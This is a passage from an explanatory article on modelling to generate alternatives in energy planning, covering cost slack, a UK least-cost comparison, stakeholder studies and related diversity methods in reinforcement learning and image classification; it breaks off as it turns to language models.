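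Incomplete searches can also bias summaries of the alternatives. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University grouped many MGA plans by similarity and found two typical ways for the United States to reach net-zero emissions at near-optimal cost. One has lower emissions from electricity and captures more CO₂ from the air, while the other uses more electricity and captures more CO₂ at its source. The researchers warn that such groups will be biased unless the search has been thorough. A type of plan that the search rarely finds may not get its own group, in which case decision makers would never hear of it.

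### Scoring what the model left out

Several studies checked whether plans of similar cost differ in ways the model ignored. Neumann and Brown looked at how evenly Europe's regions generate electricity, since surveys suggest people prefer an equal distribution. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every region generates as much as it uses over the year and approaches 1 as generation becomes concentrated in one place. For two regions with equal demand, it is 0.3 if one generates 80% of the power.

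The cheapest systems became less equal as emissions targets tightened, because the best wind and solar sites are in certain regions. For a limited extra cost, plans with less new transmission were considerably more equal. Plans with less storage tended to be less equal. But Neumann and Brown didn't search specifically for equal plans, so they warn that the near-optimal set may contain plans more equal than any they found. Minimizing the total gap between generation and demand across regions would be a direct way to look for them.

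Pedersen and colleagues scored their 500,000 near-optimal plans for European electricity on self-sufficiency, the distribution of investment, land use and building time. For building time, they assumed that each country could spend up to 10% of its GDP a year on new equipment, leaving out transmission, and counted the years until the slowest country finished. Some plans cost slightly more than the optimum but did better on equality, land use and building time.

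Plans in which countries were highly self-sufficient, with a Gini coefficient below 0.15, needed around 150 GW of backup gas plants. Plans with more solar power also tended to have more self-sufficient countries, while wind power was much more weakly correlated with self-sufficiency. A government that cares about self-sufficiency could use these patterns to narrow its choices without running the model again.

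These scores also rely on assumptions. Pedersen and colleagues count offshore wind as using no land, so moving 100 GW of wind power from land to sea saves 5,000 km². This is reasonable for farmers but leaves out effects on fishing communities. A national score can also hide local differences. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Sasse and Trutnevyte therefore divided countries in central Europe into 650 regions and estimated the social and environmental effects of 100 near-optimal plans in each.

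Plans with similar costs differed on matters outside the model, which is some of the best evidence for Brill's 1979 argument. But as in the Illinois group's 1979 land-use test, the researchers already knew which concerns to check.

### Have public bodies used the results?

Hajikazemi and Steinke credit Trutnevyte with showing that a national electricity system developed very differently from its least-cost path. They name the country as Switzerland, but Neumann and Brown's survey lists the study under the United Kingdom. The finding suggests that planners need to look beyond the optimum, but it isn't evidence that any of them used MGA to do so.

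The studies by DeCarolis, Neumann and Brown, Pedersen and their colleagues, and the one on Moroccan hydrogen, offer their results as guidance that policymakers could use. DeCarolis and colleagues, for example, suggest that if a cap on CO₂ is politically impossible, subsidies for renewable power might achieve similar cuts. None of the studies reports that a government, regulator or grid operator used its alternatives to make a decision.

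Lombardi (2021), one of the developers of SPORES, presented the method in *Is an ‘optimal’ solution desirable in practice* at a modeling meeting organized by the Energy Community, an international public body that works with the EU's neighbors on energy. The slides introduce the method but do not record any decision based on it.

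## How much extra cost should the alternatives be allowed?

The slack largely determines what MGA can find. In Neumann and Brown's model of a European power system without emissions, solar is required at a slack of 5% but optional at 10%, which amounts to €24.6 billion a year. Whoever sets the slack is guessing how much people might pay for everything the model leaves out.

If the guess is too low, the search misses good plans, as it missed plan B in the earlier example with 3% slack. If it is too high, the list fills up with plans nobody would pay for, because a search for the greatest possible difference tends to use the whole allowance. Many of the near-optimal plans in *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016) cost exactly as much as the limit allowed.

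A council that sees only such plans could conclude that any change from the cheapest plan is expensive. To check, the analyst can keep the feature the council likes and minimize cost again. In the town example, this would replace (0, 100) with the cheaper (50, 50) if the council needed only half the supply to survive a failure.

### Which values do analysts use?

Most of the studies described so far allowed 10% extra cost, a figure with no deep justification. In their 1981 sewage study, Chang and colleagues wrote that they had "arbitrarily set" the cost target 10% above the minimum.

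Later researchers give reasons for having a limit, but these reasons don't help an analyst choose between 5% and 20%. Neumann and Brown argue that a limited cost increase may be justified if it removes obstacles to cutting emissions quickly. Bergup and colleagues say MGA assumes that a maximum acceptable cost, along with technical requirements, limits people's real choices.

Trutnevyte found that earlier studies had allowed 10% to 30% extra cost, with little evidence for any particular value. The only evidence she knew of came from interviews in Switzerland, where stakeholders said they would accept 30% higher system costs to reach other goals, such as energy independence. She warns that such interview answers may not represent the real world.

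Much smaller values can be enough to find varied plans. Trutnevyte describes a 2014 study by Hara on which vehicles to build, with cost and carbon emissions as the two objectives. Plans with up to 0.5% more cost or emissions than a Pareto-optimal plan were more diverse than the Pareto-optimal plans.

### How far did the UK stray from the least-cost path?

History offers another way to choose a slack. Trutnevyte compared the UK's actual electricity system from 1990 to 2014 with the cheapest one in hindsight. She used D-EXPANSE, a simplified model with five-year steps, as follows:

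1. Collect the actual demand for electricity and, as far as possible, what fuels and power plants turned out to cost.
2. Find the plan that would have met this demand at the least total cost over the whole period.
3. Calculate what the real system cost, using the same prices, and compare the totals.
4. Repeat the comparison 500 times with costs, demand and some technical data drawn at random from ranges.

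She did this for two discount rates, which determine how much less a later cost counts than an earlier one:

| Discount rate | Extra cost, 1990–2004 | Extra cost, 1990–2014 | Range for 1990–2014 with random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 5% | 16% | 13–23% |
| 8% | 5% | 12% | 9–17% |

Over the full period, the real system was at least 9% more expensive in every random run, so errors in the inputs probably don't explain the gap. Up to 2004, the real system was no more expensive than the "optimal" one in a few runs at the lower discount rate. This is possible because the optimal plan minimizes cost over 25 years and may involve more spending at the start.

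Much of the difference came from gas plants, which British companies built quickly in the early 1990s. The least-cost plan had fewer of them and more coal and nuclear plants. The model's inputs included the rise in gas prices after 2000, which investors in 1992 could not have known about. The regulator also wanted new companies to compete with the dominant generators. So it let regional electricity companies pass the cost of power from new gas plants on to their customers, despite evidence that these plants could be more expensive than the ones they replaced.

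Only the second of these causes is a reason to allow slack, because customers paid extra for competition, an objective the model left out. The gap of 9% to 23% also includes the effect of a wrong guess about gas prices, which nobody chose to pay for, so it doesn't measure how much people were willing to pay for unmodeled objectives. But with a gap that large, a slack of 5% would have excluded the system the UK built.

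Climate policy also complicates the comparison. It led the UK to build more renewable power after 2005, but the model had no limit on emissions. Trutnevyte argues that a limit from 2008 onward would have made little difference, because demand fell after the economic crisis and the least-cost plan added no new plants then. This is plausible, but a plan optimized over the whole period with that limit might have included different plants in the 1990s.

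Trutnevyte then set the slack at the largest gaps she had found, 23% for the lower discount rate and 17% for the higher one, and generated 500 near-optimal plans for each set of inputs. This choice guaranteed that the real system's total cost would fall within the limits. The plans' emissions also ranged widely enough to include the real emissions, which the slack didn't guarantee. But she writes that one of the plans would match what happened only by "sheer luck", and recommends using the plans to find upper and lower bounds.

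Adopting 23% as a general rule would be a mistake, because the test covers one country during the privatization of its power industry. Trutnevyte says that tests elsewhere are necessary before anyone can generalize. She also suggests repeating the test with the costs people expected at the time, which could show a smaller gap. The gap also grew with the length of the period, from 5% after 15 years to between 12% and 16% after 25.

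### Would a market build the costlier plan?

There is an economic argument for expecting the least-cost plan. Trutnevyte explains that models of this kind assume a market in balance maximizes the combined benefit to producers and consumers. If demand is fixed, this means minimizing the cost of supply. A costlier plan would then arise only if something outside the model covered the extra cost. In the town example, source X can supply everything at 10 per unit, so the owner of source Y, whose costs are 11 per unit, can't sell anything without a loss. Under the plan (50, 50), someone would have to cover a loss of 1 on each of Y's 50 units.

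Trutnevyte replies that real markets don't work this way. Many companies and consumers with different aims shape an energy system, and they often settle for something good enough. This is a good reason to doubt that the cheapest plan will happen, but it doesn't explain who would pay for any particular alternative.

The mathematics of linear programs gives a more specific answer: a near-optimal plan can be the cheapest plan at different prices. Suppose an analyst minimizes a weighted sum of totals, w·z, within the cost limit. Let μ be the amount by which w·z would fall if the budget were one unit larger. If μ is above zero, the same plan also minimizes

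cᵀx + (w/μ)·z

subject to the original constraints alone. The second term acts like a tax on each total with a positive weight and a subsidy for each total with a negative one.

With a slack of 5%, minimizing the power bought from X gives the town (50, 50). One more unit of budget would let the town replace one more unit from X with one from Y, so μ is 1 and the tax is 1 per unit. Power from X then costs buyers 11 per unit, the same as power from Y, so every way to buy 100 units costs the same. The tax therefore makes (50, 50) possible in a competitive market but doesn't single it out. A rule that the town must buy at least 50 units from Y, used instead of the tax, would single it out.

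The objection is therefore right that somebody has to pay, but governments often arrange this through taxes, subsidies and building restrictions. An analyst can calculate the payment each alternative would need, and decision-makers can ask whether anyone would pay it. For example, avoiding onshore wind in Europe at a slack of 4% would have to be worth up to about €9.8 billion a year to those who pay.

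The total cost also doesn't show who gains and who loses. *How Power Prices and Renewables' Market Values Differ* (Finke, Bertsch and Weber, 2023) examines electricity prices and renewables' market value, the average price their power earns, in different near-optimal systems. Suppose solar farms produce so much at noon that the price collapses. Adding more batteries than the least-cost plan contains would raise the total cost slightly but also raise the noon price. Solar investors might prefer that plan, while battery owners would lose money unless someone compensated them.

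### Shadow prices of near-optimal plans

A shadow price is the change in cost from tightening a constraint by one unit. At the town's optimum, the shadow price of demand is 10, because an extra unit of power would come from X.

When the computer searches for a near-optimal plan, it minimizes something other than cost, so its shadow prices are not in money. Suppose the town minimizes its purchases from X with a slack of 5%, and demand rises from 100 to 101 while the budget stays at 1,050. The plan changes from (50, 50) to (61, 40), so one more unit of demand requires 11 more units from X. Avoiding each of those 11 units would take 1 more unit of budget, so the shadow price of demand in money is 11.

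This can change which other investments are worth making. A factory's offer to use one unit less for a payment of 10.5 is too expensive under the cheapest plan, but it saves 0.5 for a town that has decided to buy no more than 50 units from X. Hajikazemi and Steinke report that researchers have derived near-optimal shadow prices to find cost-effective ways to make energy systems more flexible.

### How large are the errors in the cost data?

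According to Bergup and colleagues, DeCarolis suggested in 2011 that near-optimal plans may also approximate the effect of changes in the model's costs. If so, a plan that would be cheapest at the true costs should be within the slack, but this is guaranteed only if the slack is large compared with the errors in those costs.

Suppose every cost in the model could be wrong by up to a share δ in either direction. Let x* be the cheapest plan at the assumed costs c, and x′ the cheapest at the true costs c′. If no cost or quantity is negative, then

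c·x′ ≤ c′·x′/(1 − δ) ≤ c′·x*/(1 − δ) ≤ c·x* (1 + δ)/(1 − δ).

The first and last steps use the limit on the errors, and the middle one holds because x′ is cheapest at the true costs. A slack of 2δ/(1 − δ) is therefore always enough to include the truly cheapest plan:

| Largest error in any cost | Slack that is always enough |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 50% |

The usual 10% allowance covers errors of only up to 4.8%. Suppose the town's power really costs 10.5 from X and 10.45 from Y, so both assumed prices are wrong by 5%. The cheapest plan is then to buy everything from Y, which looked 10% more expensive than X at the assumed prices.

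Real errors can be much larger than 5%. For example, one European study in the previous section assumed a solar panel price more than twice as high as another did. The formula describes the worst case, and a smaller slack is often enough, such as when all costs are wrong by a similar percentage. But a slack of 10% doesn't guarantee that an MGA run has accounted for uncertain costs. A more direct way to account for them is to repeat the search with different costs, as Grochowicz and others did with different weather years.

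Because of these errors, the slack also shouldn't be interpreted too precisely, and a choice between 5% and 6% means little. If costs may be wrong by 5% in either direction, a plan that appears to cost 5% more than the cheapest could, in the worst cases, cost anywhere from 5% less to 16% more. In the UK test, the gap ranged from 13% to 23% at the lower discount rate when the inputs varied. That spread of 10 percentage points is as wide as the slack many studies use.

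### Ten percent of what?

The same percentage can represent different amounts of money. Suppose a country spends €20 billion a year on electricity and €80 billion on energy as a whole. A slack of 10% is €2 billion in a model of electricity and €8 billion in a model of all energy. A plan from the larger model could spend all of the extra €8 billion on electricity, which would raise the cost of electricity by 40%.

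A percentage slack also complicates comparisons between scenarios, because a scenario with a higher least cost gets a higher spending limit. If the least cost is €100 billion in one scenario and €106 billion in another, a slack of 10% sets limits of €110 billion and €116.6 billion. *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* (2023) instead uses one absolute limit for all its scenarios, so that their near-optimal sets are directly comparable. With a limit of €110 billion, the second scenario would have a slack of only 3.8%. A shared limit makes sense if people have a fixed amount to spend, but a scenario may then have a smaller set of alternatives only because its least cost is higher.

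Trutnevyte measured slack, the extra cost allowed, by total cost at the end of the period and suggested testing other definitions. A plan could stay within 10% of the cheapest plan's total cost over 25 years and still cost far more than that plan in the first five years, and those early costs may be what voters notice.

### Reporting several levels of slack

Analysts can report results at several levels of allowed extra cost, as Neumann and Brown did, rather than relying on one. Readers can then apply their own limit and see which conclusions depend on the limit chosen.

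In a linear model, results at a few slack levels also put limits on the results at levels between them. If a plan without onshore wind costs 4% more than the cheapest plan, an equal mix of the two costs 2% more and has half as much onshore wind as the cheapest plan. The minimum amount of onshore wind at 2% slack is therefore no more than half the amount in the cheapest plan. For the same reason, the first percent of slack widens the range of each total at least as much as the second does, which helps explain why very small slacks can allow large changes. Models with yes-or-no choices don't follow this rule, and an extra percent may add nothing until the slack is enough to pay for another plant.

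The analyst can also require a feature, such as no onshore wind, and minimize cost, without choosing a cost limit in advance. The increase over the original minimum cost is the smallest slack that allows the feature. This works only for features someone has thought of.

Modelers can also allow slack in objectives other than cost. In a thesis with case studies of the European grid and Belgium's energy system, Dubois calculated the minimum capacities needed to stay close to the optimum in cost or in invested energy, the energy it takes to build and run the system.

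Using several levels of allowed extra cost and several objectives makes the results harder to explain. Trutnevyte notes that users of energy scenarios sometimes prefer a simple answer even when it is too simple, and that explaining just a handful of scenarios has proved difficult.

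## Do people decide better when shown different alternatives?

MGA helps only if people who see a few very different plans notice what the model leaves out and choose better as a result. Researchers have to watch people decide to find out whether this happens, but Bergup and colleagues report that most studies with energy system models lack well-structured contact with stakeholders.

### How to tell whether a decision is better

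To measure whether a choice is good, an experimenter has to know the omitted goal and keep it out of the model. In the town example, suppose sources X and Y each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year, but never fail together. If the town loses more than half its supply, the damage is 1,000. The council knows about this risk, but the model ignores it. One version of the experiment offers three similar plans and the other offers three different ones:

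| Plan | Offered in | Cost in the model | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 0) | both sets | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| (97, 3) | similar set | 1,003 | 100 | 1,103 |
| (94, 6) | similar set | 1,006 | 100 | 1,106 |
| (50, 50) | different set | 1,050 | 0 | 1,050 |
| (0, 100) | different set | 1,100 | 100 | 1,200 |

A council that sees the value of (50, 50) ends up 50 better off than with any of the similar plans. But a council that picks at random does worse with the different set, averaging a total of 1,117 instead of 1,103. One that looks only at the model's costs picks (100, 0) from either set and gains nothing. With the different set, a council that splits its other choices evenly has to pick (50, 50) more than half the time to beat one that always buys everything from X.

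So variety helps people if they can recognize a good plan, but can harm them otherwise. The experimenter can calculate the totals here because they invented the damage. In a real project nobody knows the true totals, so researchers usually report what people preferred or learned.

### The 1990 experiment

In a 1990 experiment, Brill and colleagues compared showing people a few different alternatives with showing them a set of similar ones, such as sensitivity analysis might produce. According to the abstract, the evidence supports the assumption that a person and a model together perform better with the different alternatives. The abstract doesn't give the task, the number of participants, the measure of performance or the size of the difference, so it is evidence for the direction of the effect but can't support a claim about how much MGA improves decisions.

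The comparison also leaves out two situations that planners often face. In one, officials receive only the cheapest plan and then argue about changes to it. In the other, they receive hundreds of plans. We can't infer from an advantage over a set of similar plans how a few different plans would compare with just one or with hundreds. Two of the researchers, Brill and Hopkins, had also helped develop the method, so it would be valuable for someone else to repeat the experiment.

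Experiments on how people come up with ideas offer some indirect support. Innovation Growth Lab's *Domain experts are essential for creativity in the algorithmic age* describes two on sustainability problems, one with 104 people in a laboratory and the other with 245 creators from more than 40 countries. Experts who used an ordinary search engine were no more creative than complete novices. With a search tool that returned more diverse information, the experts' solutions were 11% more creative, and they did much better than the novices.

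This fits the Illinois group's hope that alternatives would help people think of plans not on the list. It also suggests that a varied set might help an engineer who knows the town's power lines more than it helps a newcomer. But the participants invented solutions rather than choosing between finished plans, and a creative idea isn't necessarily a good decision.

### Projects with real participants

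Some of the most detailed recent work took place at Ruhr University Bochum, the campus that Bergup and colleagues studied. Finke, Esser and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling to generate alternatives for the energy transition*, describe an earlier project there, which they call participatory MGA. It had five steps:

1. The modelers met stakeholder groups to define the problem.
2. They exchanged data with the groups while they built and checked a model of the campus's power, heating and cooling.
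3. They presented the cheapest plan and identified the slack and the variables in which the alternatives should differ.
4. They ran MGA and presented the alternatives.
5. They held a workshop to turn the experience into a process that other organizations could use.

With only 1% extra cost allowed, the modelers could already tell which of seven heating options were necessary and which were optional. The options included geothermal heat, waste heat from a data center, heat pumps and pellet boilers. The modelers then compared five alternatives against the stakeholders' interests. Their slides don't show which one the university preferred, or how people would have decided if they had seen only the cheapest plan.

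It is also unclear how much influence the participants had. The slides show the choice of slack and variables as part of the exchange with stakeholders. But Bergup and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, write that participation mainly served to fit the model to the real campus, and that stakeholders' interests didn't guide how the alternatives differed. They add that stakeholders found the large set of alternatives hard to interpret.

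For value-focused MGA, which starts from people's goals, Bergup and colleagues interviewed 16 people, including university managers, building operators, student and staff representatives, utility providers and a member of a climate initiative. They turned the interviewees' goals into 11 measures, such as yearly running costs, exposure to price swings and the number of truck deliveries to campus. Twelve interviewees returned for a second interview, and two of them answered jointly, which gave 11 sets of preferences.

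These people never chose from a list of the 691 plans. They explained how much each goal mattered and compared a few hypothetical plans, and a program used their answers to rank the real ones. Most didn't accept that a very good result on one goal makes up for a very bad result on another, so the researchers used a formula that favors balanced plans. If vⱼ is a plan's score on goal j, from 0 to 1, and wⱼ is the weight of that goal, the plan's value is

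V = (Σ wⱼvⱼ^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.2.

Suppose two goals are equally important. A plan that scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other has a value of 0.34, while a plan that scores 0.5 on both has a value of 0.5. With a plain average (γ = 1), both plans would have a value of 0.5.

The cheapest plan ranked between about 50th and 200th, depending on whose preferences the program used. It was in the top tenth for only three of the 11 people, and no plan was in the top tenth for everyone. People with similar rankings often came from different parts of the institution. Yet every plan in anyone's top tenth used the geothermal plant and the data center's heat as much as possible, even though the geothermal plant is expensive to build.

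Bergup and colleagues conclude that people seem to accept extra cost to do better on other goals, but the ranking is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. Even at 200th, the cheapest plan is in the top 29% of the 691 plans. Several plans score almost equally well for each person, so a lower-ranked plan may be only slightly worse. A plan chosen for cost alone was also unlikely to come first once the score included land use, truck traffic and nine other measures. Participants also didn't have to pay the extra cost or justify it to a budget committee.

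The study also shows that people can name goals a model omits without comparing plans. In the interviews, several people called technical reliability important, and some suggested storing heat or using waste heat from a nearby wastewater plant. The model included none of these, so the ranking doesn't account for them.

Vågerö and others took a more interactive approach and, according to Bergup and colleagues, built a tool that let real stakeholders explore a large set of near-optimal plans. The researchers chose the performance measures themselves and inferred participants' preferences mainly from the technology mixes they selected. These participants also seemed willing to accept extra cost. Their choices show what they preferred while using the tool, which may differ from what they would have chosen after a year of public debate.

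Forskning.no's *Slik kan energisystemet bli hvis fem organisasjoner får mye større gjennomslag* (2026) describes a Norwegian project that produced a separate energy plan for each of five organizations. Researchers interviewed representatives of an industry federation, a trade union confederation and three environmental groups. They put each organization's priorities into a model of Norway's whole energy system and calculated how the country could meet its energy needs until 2050. All five support the national climate targets and want more renewable energy, but yearly electricity production ranged from about 209 TWh in the industry federation's plan to more than 257 TWh in the plan of ZERO, one of the environmental groups.

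Some organizations had priorities with consequences they didn't want. An organization that discovers this has learned something important, whether or not it then makes a better decision.

These accounts don't compare the participants' decisions with those of similar people who saw only the optimum. *A review of participatory modelling techniques for energy transition scenarios* (2025) finds a broader gap between what participatory modeling could do in theory and how researchers apply it, and calls for more rigorous empirical work. Researchers could randomly show some planning groups only the cheapest plan and others a varied set of plans, then count the new concerns each group raises and ask a year later whether it still supports its choice. This would test whether seeing alternatives makes people notice more, though it wouldn't measure the true value of a decision.

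### Hundreds of plans

The Illinois group wanted a small number of alternatives, and value-focused MGA produced 691. Spending one minute on each would take eleven and a half hours. Comparing every pair would take far longer, because n plans form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five plans form 10 pairs, 20 plans form 190, and 691 plans form 238,395.

People who face many options often pick one that is easy to justify, according to research summarized in *Choice Overload as an antidote to algorithm aversion* (2024). The cheapest plan is usually the easiest for a council to defend, so a very long list might make the council more likely to choose the optimum. But the effect isn't reliable. The paper's experiment tested whether offering people several human experts and several superior algorithms would push them toward an algorithm, which was easier to justify. According to the paper's subtitle, this didn't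 work for men and increased women's aversion to algorithms.

*Prototyping Dynamics* (2011), a study of what happens when designers share several prototypes, cites research showing that working on several designs can make people less attached to any one of them and more candid in their criticism. It also cites research showing that more options can paralyze a group and make agreement harder. These findings don't establish the maximum number of energy plans people can compare, which probably depends on how complicated the plans are and how much time people have. Five, the number used in the Bochum project, is reasonable for a meeting.

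Analysts therefore have to reduce the set, which always requires deciding what matters. One way is to group similar plans and show one from each. Suppose four plans produce the same amount of power: wind in the north, wind in the south, solar in the north and solar in the south. An analyst who groups them by technology might show only the two northern plans. Northern residents who oppose any construction nearby would then not learn that the project could be built in the south. An analyst who groups the plans by location would show one in each region, but both might be wind farms.

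Another way is to discard plans that score badly. If the analyst uses only the scores already in the model, this repeats the original problem by excluding plan B from the earlier example, which causes far less disruption than plan A.

Bergup and colleagues used people's own preferences instead. In the full set of 691 plans, the only clear must-have was electricity from the grid, because the campus has few other sources. When the researchers kept only each person's top-ranked tenth of the plans, the ranges of four heating and cooling technologies shrank by more than 65%, and the range of high-temperature heat pumps shrank by about 82%. A committee could use these narrower ranges much more easily. But the ranking counts only the goals in the scoring formula, so a plan doesn't rank higher for an advantage nobody has noticed, even if it is the plan's main one. The cutoff of one tenth was also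 the researchers' choice.

An interactive tool can avoid the need for a short list. The user moves a slider for one total, and the tool shows what is still possible for the others. In the town example with a slack of 10%, a council that asks for at least 40 units from Y would learn that it can buy at most 66 from X. The method of mixing known plans described earlier is fast enough for this. People then see only the plans they ask about, but they can ask only about totals that have sliders. If every slider controls a type of power plant, a shopkeeper can't use the tool to find a plan that keeps the shopping street open.

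### Who decides what people see?

Whoever selects the alternatives can steer the choice. Suppose an analyst wants the town to buy everything from X and shows the council (100, 0), (100, 9.1) and (0, 100). All three plans are within a slack of 10%, and they are the three corners of the near-optimal set, so the selection looks fair and complete. But none of them keeps half the supply if the larger source fails, so a council worried about a failure will probably conclude that protection is impossible and take the cheapest plan. The analyst may not intend this, because many search methods return only corners.

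Showing only the cheapest plan steers people even more, since they have nothing to compare it with. But people shown a set of alternatives may wrongly think they have seen every possible plan.

Analysts can reduce their influence by letting participants set the directions of the search. In value-focused MGA, the researchers made two groups of technologies for most measures: those that raise the measure most and those that raise it least. The solver then pushed the groups up and down at slacks from 1% to 30%. Compared with a conventional search that varied one technology at a time, this widened the range of results for investment cost, staffing, technical difficulty and space used on campus.

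That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking people, because for all four of these measures the new search varied the equipment's capacity, while the conventional search varied only how much energy the equipment produced. Some of the improvement may come from this difference. Bergup and colleagues also warn that the solver changes whichever technology in a group is cheapest to change, even if another affects the goal more.

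Researchers also keep considerable influence when they ask people for their goals. Bergup and colleagues prompted the interviewees with a list of goals from earlier studies and then decided how to measure the answers. One person gave little weight to the energy diversity measure because it ignored the diversity of suppliers. Another gave it no weight because more kinds of equipment would require more staff. The two utility providers helped list the goals but did not help weigh them.

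People who can't describe their goals may still recognize a plan they like. In *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, Lombardi and Pfenninger (2025) have people pick their favorites from a first set of plans, and the computer then searches for more plans that match those preferences. The first set matters a great deal because people can't pick a plan that isn't in it. Bergup and colleagues note that no real stakeholders took part in this work, so it shows how the procedure operates but not whether people would use it well.

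A more radical solution is to open the whole near-optimal set to everyone. If the map is complete to a known tolerance, like the one Hajikazemi and Steinke computed for Europe, an analyst can't hide a type of plan by leaving it off a list. But someone still has to choose the totals and the slack, and anyone with a question outside those choices must request a new search.

A planning body could choose the totals with the people affected, then publish the whole set and the rule for picking the short list. It could also let any group add a plan, much as each Norwegian organization had its own. If shopkeepers learned late that the cheapest plan would close their street, they could then ask the analyst for the cheapest plan that keeps it open and present it to the council.

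## Can AI systems generate good answers that really differ?

MGA needs an optimization model, and many decisions don't have one. A council could instead ask an AI system for five different plans, but this helps only if all five are good and the differences between them matter. Researchers in several areas of machine learning have worked on this problem. The work closest to MGA is in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible.

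### Different ways to earn nearly the same reward

A reinforcement learning program learns a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. Training normally aims for the one policy that earns the most. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, trained a whole set of policies instead. If v(π) is the reward that policy π earns and v* is the most that any policy can earn, DOMiNO's problem is:

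maximize Diversity(π₁, …, πₙ)

subject to v(πᵢ) ≥ αv* for every policy πᵢ.

With α = 0.9, every policy's reward must be at least 90% of the best, much as a 10% slack in MGA keeps every plan's cost within 10% of the lowest.

| | MGA | DOMiNO |
|---|---|---|
| Result | several plans | several policies |
| Quality limit | cᵀx ≤ (1 + ε)ν* | v(π) ≥ αv* |
| Source of the best score | a solver finds and proves it | the first policy's reward, which changes during training |
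| What counts as different | what each plan builds or buys | average positions and speeds of a simulated body's joints |

Zahavy and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Reward is linear in those frequencies, just as cost is linear in the amounts a town buys, so the formulas are alike in this way too. With only a few situations, an analyst could write the problem as a linear program and apply MGA to it directly. A simulated robot faces far too many situations for that, so DOMiNO uses a neural network, which doesn't provide the proof that a solver would.

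DOMiNO measures diversity by the distance from each policy to the one most like it, much as Chang and colleagues scored each new sewage plan by its distance from the nearest earlier plan. The first policy is trained without regard to diversity, and its reward is used to set a minimum for the others. As *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) explains, training for each of the other policies focuses on reward while the policy is below that minimum and on diversity once the policy meets it.

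In one test, a simulated two-legged body had to stand up. With α = 0.9, DOMiNO found ten policies. Some stood on both legs, some stood on one leg and lifted the other forward or backward, and others spread their legs or stamped. Lowering α produced more variety. The researchers also tried adding reward and diversity together with fixed weights, but small changes in the weights switched the results from varied but bad to good but similar.

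They then changed the simulated body or its surroundings, ran each policy ten times and kept the best policy. When the change was small, that policy did about as well as a single policy trained only for reward. When the change was large, it earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward.

An earlier method, SMERL, shows more clearly why this works. In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) required each policy's reward to be within a fixed amount ε of the best reward found by ordinary training. They trained a second network to identify each policy from the situations it visited. Policies that met the reward requirement earned a bonus for being easy to identify, which encouraged the policies to visit different situations.

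The researchers trained five policies at a time in a single environment, then added obstacles, pushed on a joint or switched off some motors. One task was to move a simulated cheetah to a goal. Here are the five policies' scores at three strengths of push (closer to zero is better):

| Push | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, as in training | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | −72.3 |
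| 300 | −222.7 | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1238.7 | −424.1 |
| 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | −283.7 | −1196.3 | −669.5 |

Policy 5 was the best in training but second worst at a push of 300. Policy 3 was the worst in training and by far the best at a push of 500. A rule that kept only policies within 50 points of the best training score would have removed policy 3. Brill's argument about unmodeled objectives applies here to an unexpected push.

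Across the tests, SMERL was at least as robust as ordinary training, even when ordinary training also produced five policies. Simply adding the diversity bonus to the reward did better than SMERL on one combination of task and damage, and every method failed when the changes were very large. Kumar and colleagues proved that their approach can handle changes that make some near-optimal policy the new best one, provided that policy still moves the same way as before. An obstacle across the shortest path is one such change if a slightly longer path is still open.

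These results depend on trying every policy in the new environment and measuring which works best. A robot can do this in a few minutes, but a town can't build five power systems and keep the one that survives a failure. So people have to recognize the best plan before building it.

*Dual-Force* (2025) builds on the same constraint for programs that learn from recorded data instead of fresh trials, and *Trajectory First* (2025) uses it to search for varied policies. Neither Zahavy and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues mention MGA in the main text of their papers. The formulas match, but that doesn't show that either field borrowed from the other.

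### Models that fit the same data but disagree on new cases

A similar problem arises when a program learns to classify pictures. Suppose every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A program that recognizes the animals and one that recognizes the ground will both classify every training picture correctly. They will disagree only on pictures that break this pattern, such as one of a cow on sand.

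This happens with medical images too. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) mentions a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin chest tube to treat it. A program trained on these X-rays can learn to look for the tube and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

Lee and colleagues define a near-optimal set for this problem. If L(f) is the error of a program f on data like the training data, the set is { f : L(f) ≤ ε }. Training normally picks one member of the set, usually one that relies on the most obvious feature. Their method, DivDis, works as follows:

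1. Train a network that makes several separate predictions for each picture, and require all of them to be accurate on the labeled training pictures.
2. Show the network unlabeled pictures from the new setting, and train the predictions to be statistically independent of one another there.
3. Find the new pictures on which the predictions disagree most, and ask a person to label a few.
4. Keep the predictor that gets the most of these right.

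Step 2 calls for independence because two predictors can disagree completely while using the same feature, as when one always gives the opposite answer to the other. Maximizing variables in the sewage study led to a similar flaw, with one sewer carrying water out and another carrying some of it back.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of birds. In training, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. They measured accuracy on the group of pictures classified least accurately, such as waterbirds on land. DivDis reached 82.4% with two predictors. Two networks trained separately reached 34.8%, and using extra labels to choose the better one raised this only to 36.0%, probably because both had learned to rely on the background. In tests of this kind, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting beat two other methods that used 128 labels.

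It also identified tumors with 90.4% accuracy in a large set of tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. The next best method reached 86.7%. But on a set of celebrity photographs, its accuracy on the worst group was only 55%, while an older method reached 81.1% when researchers could tune it with labels for each group.

DivDis treats two predictors as the same if they agree on all the unlabeled pictures. If those pictures contain no cows in the desert, nothing in the method separates a predictor that relies on the animal from one that relies on the ground. Likewise, an MGA analyst who explores only national totals has no way to separate plans that differ only in location. DivDis has the advantage that a few labels can show which predictor is right. Lee and colleagues connect their work to "Rashomon sets", groups of models that explain the same data about equally well,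 but don't mention MGA.

### Near-copies from language models

A language model can write a plan for almost any problem. It picks its words partly at random, so asking the same question again can give a new answer, but it is often nearly the same as the old one.

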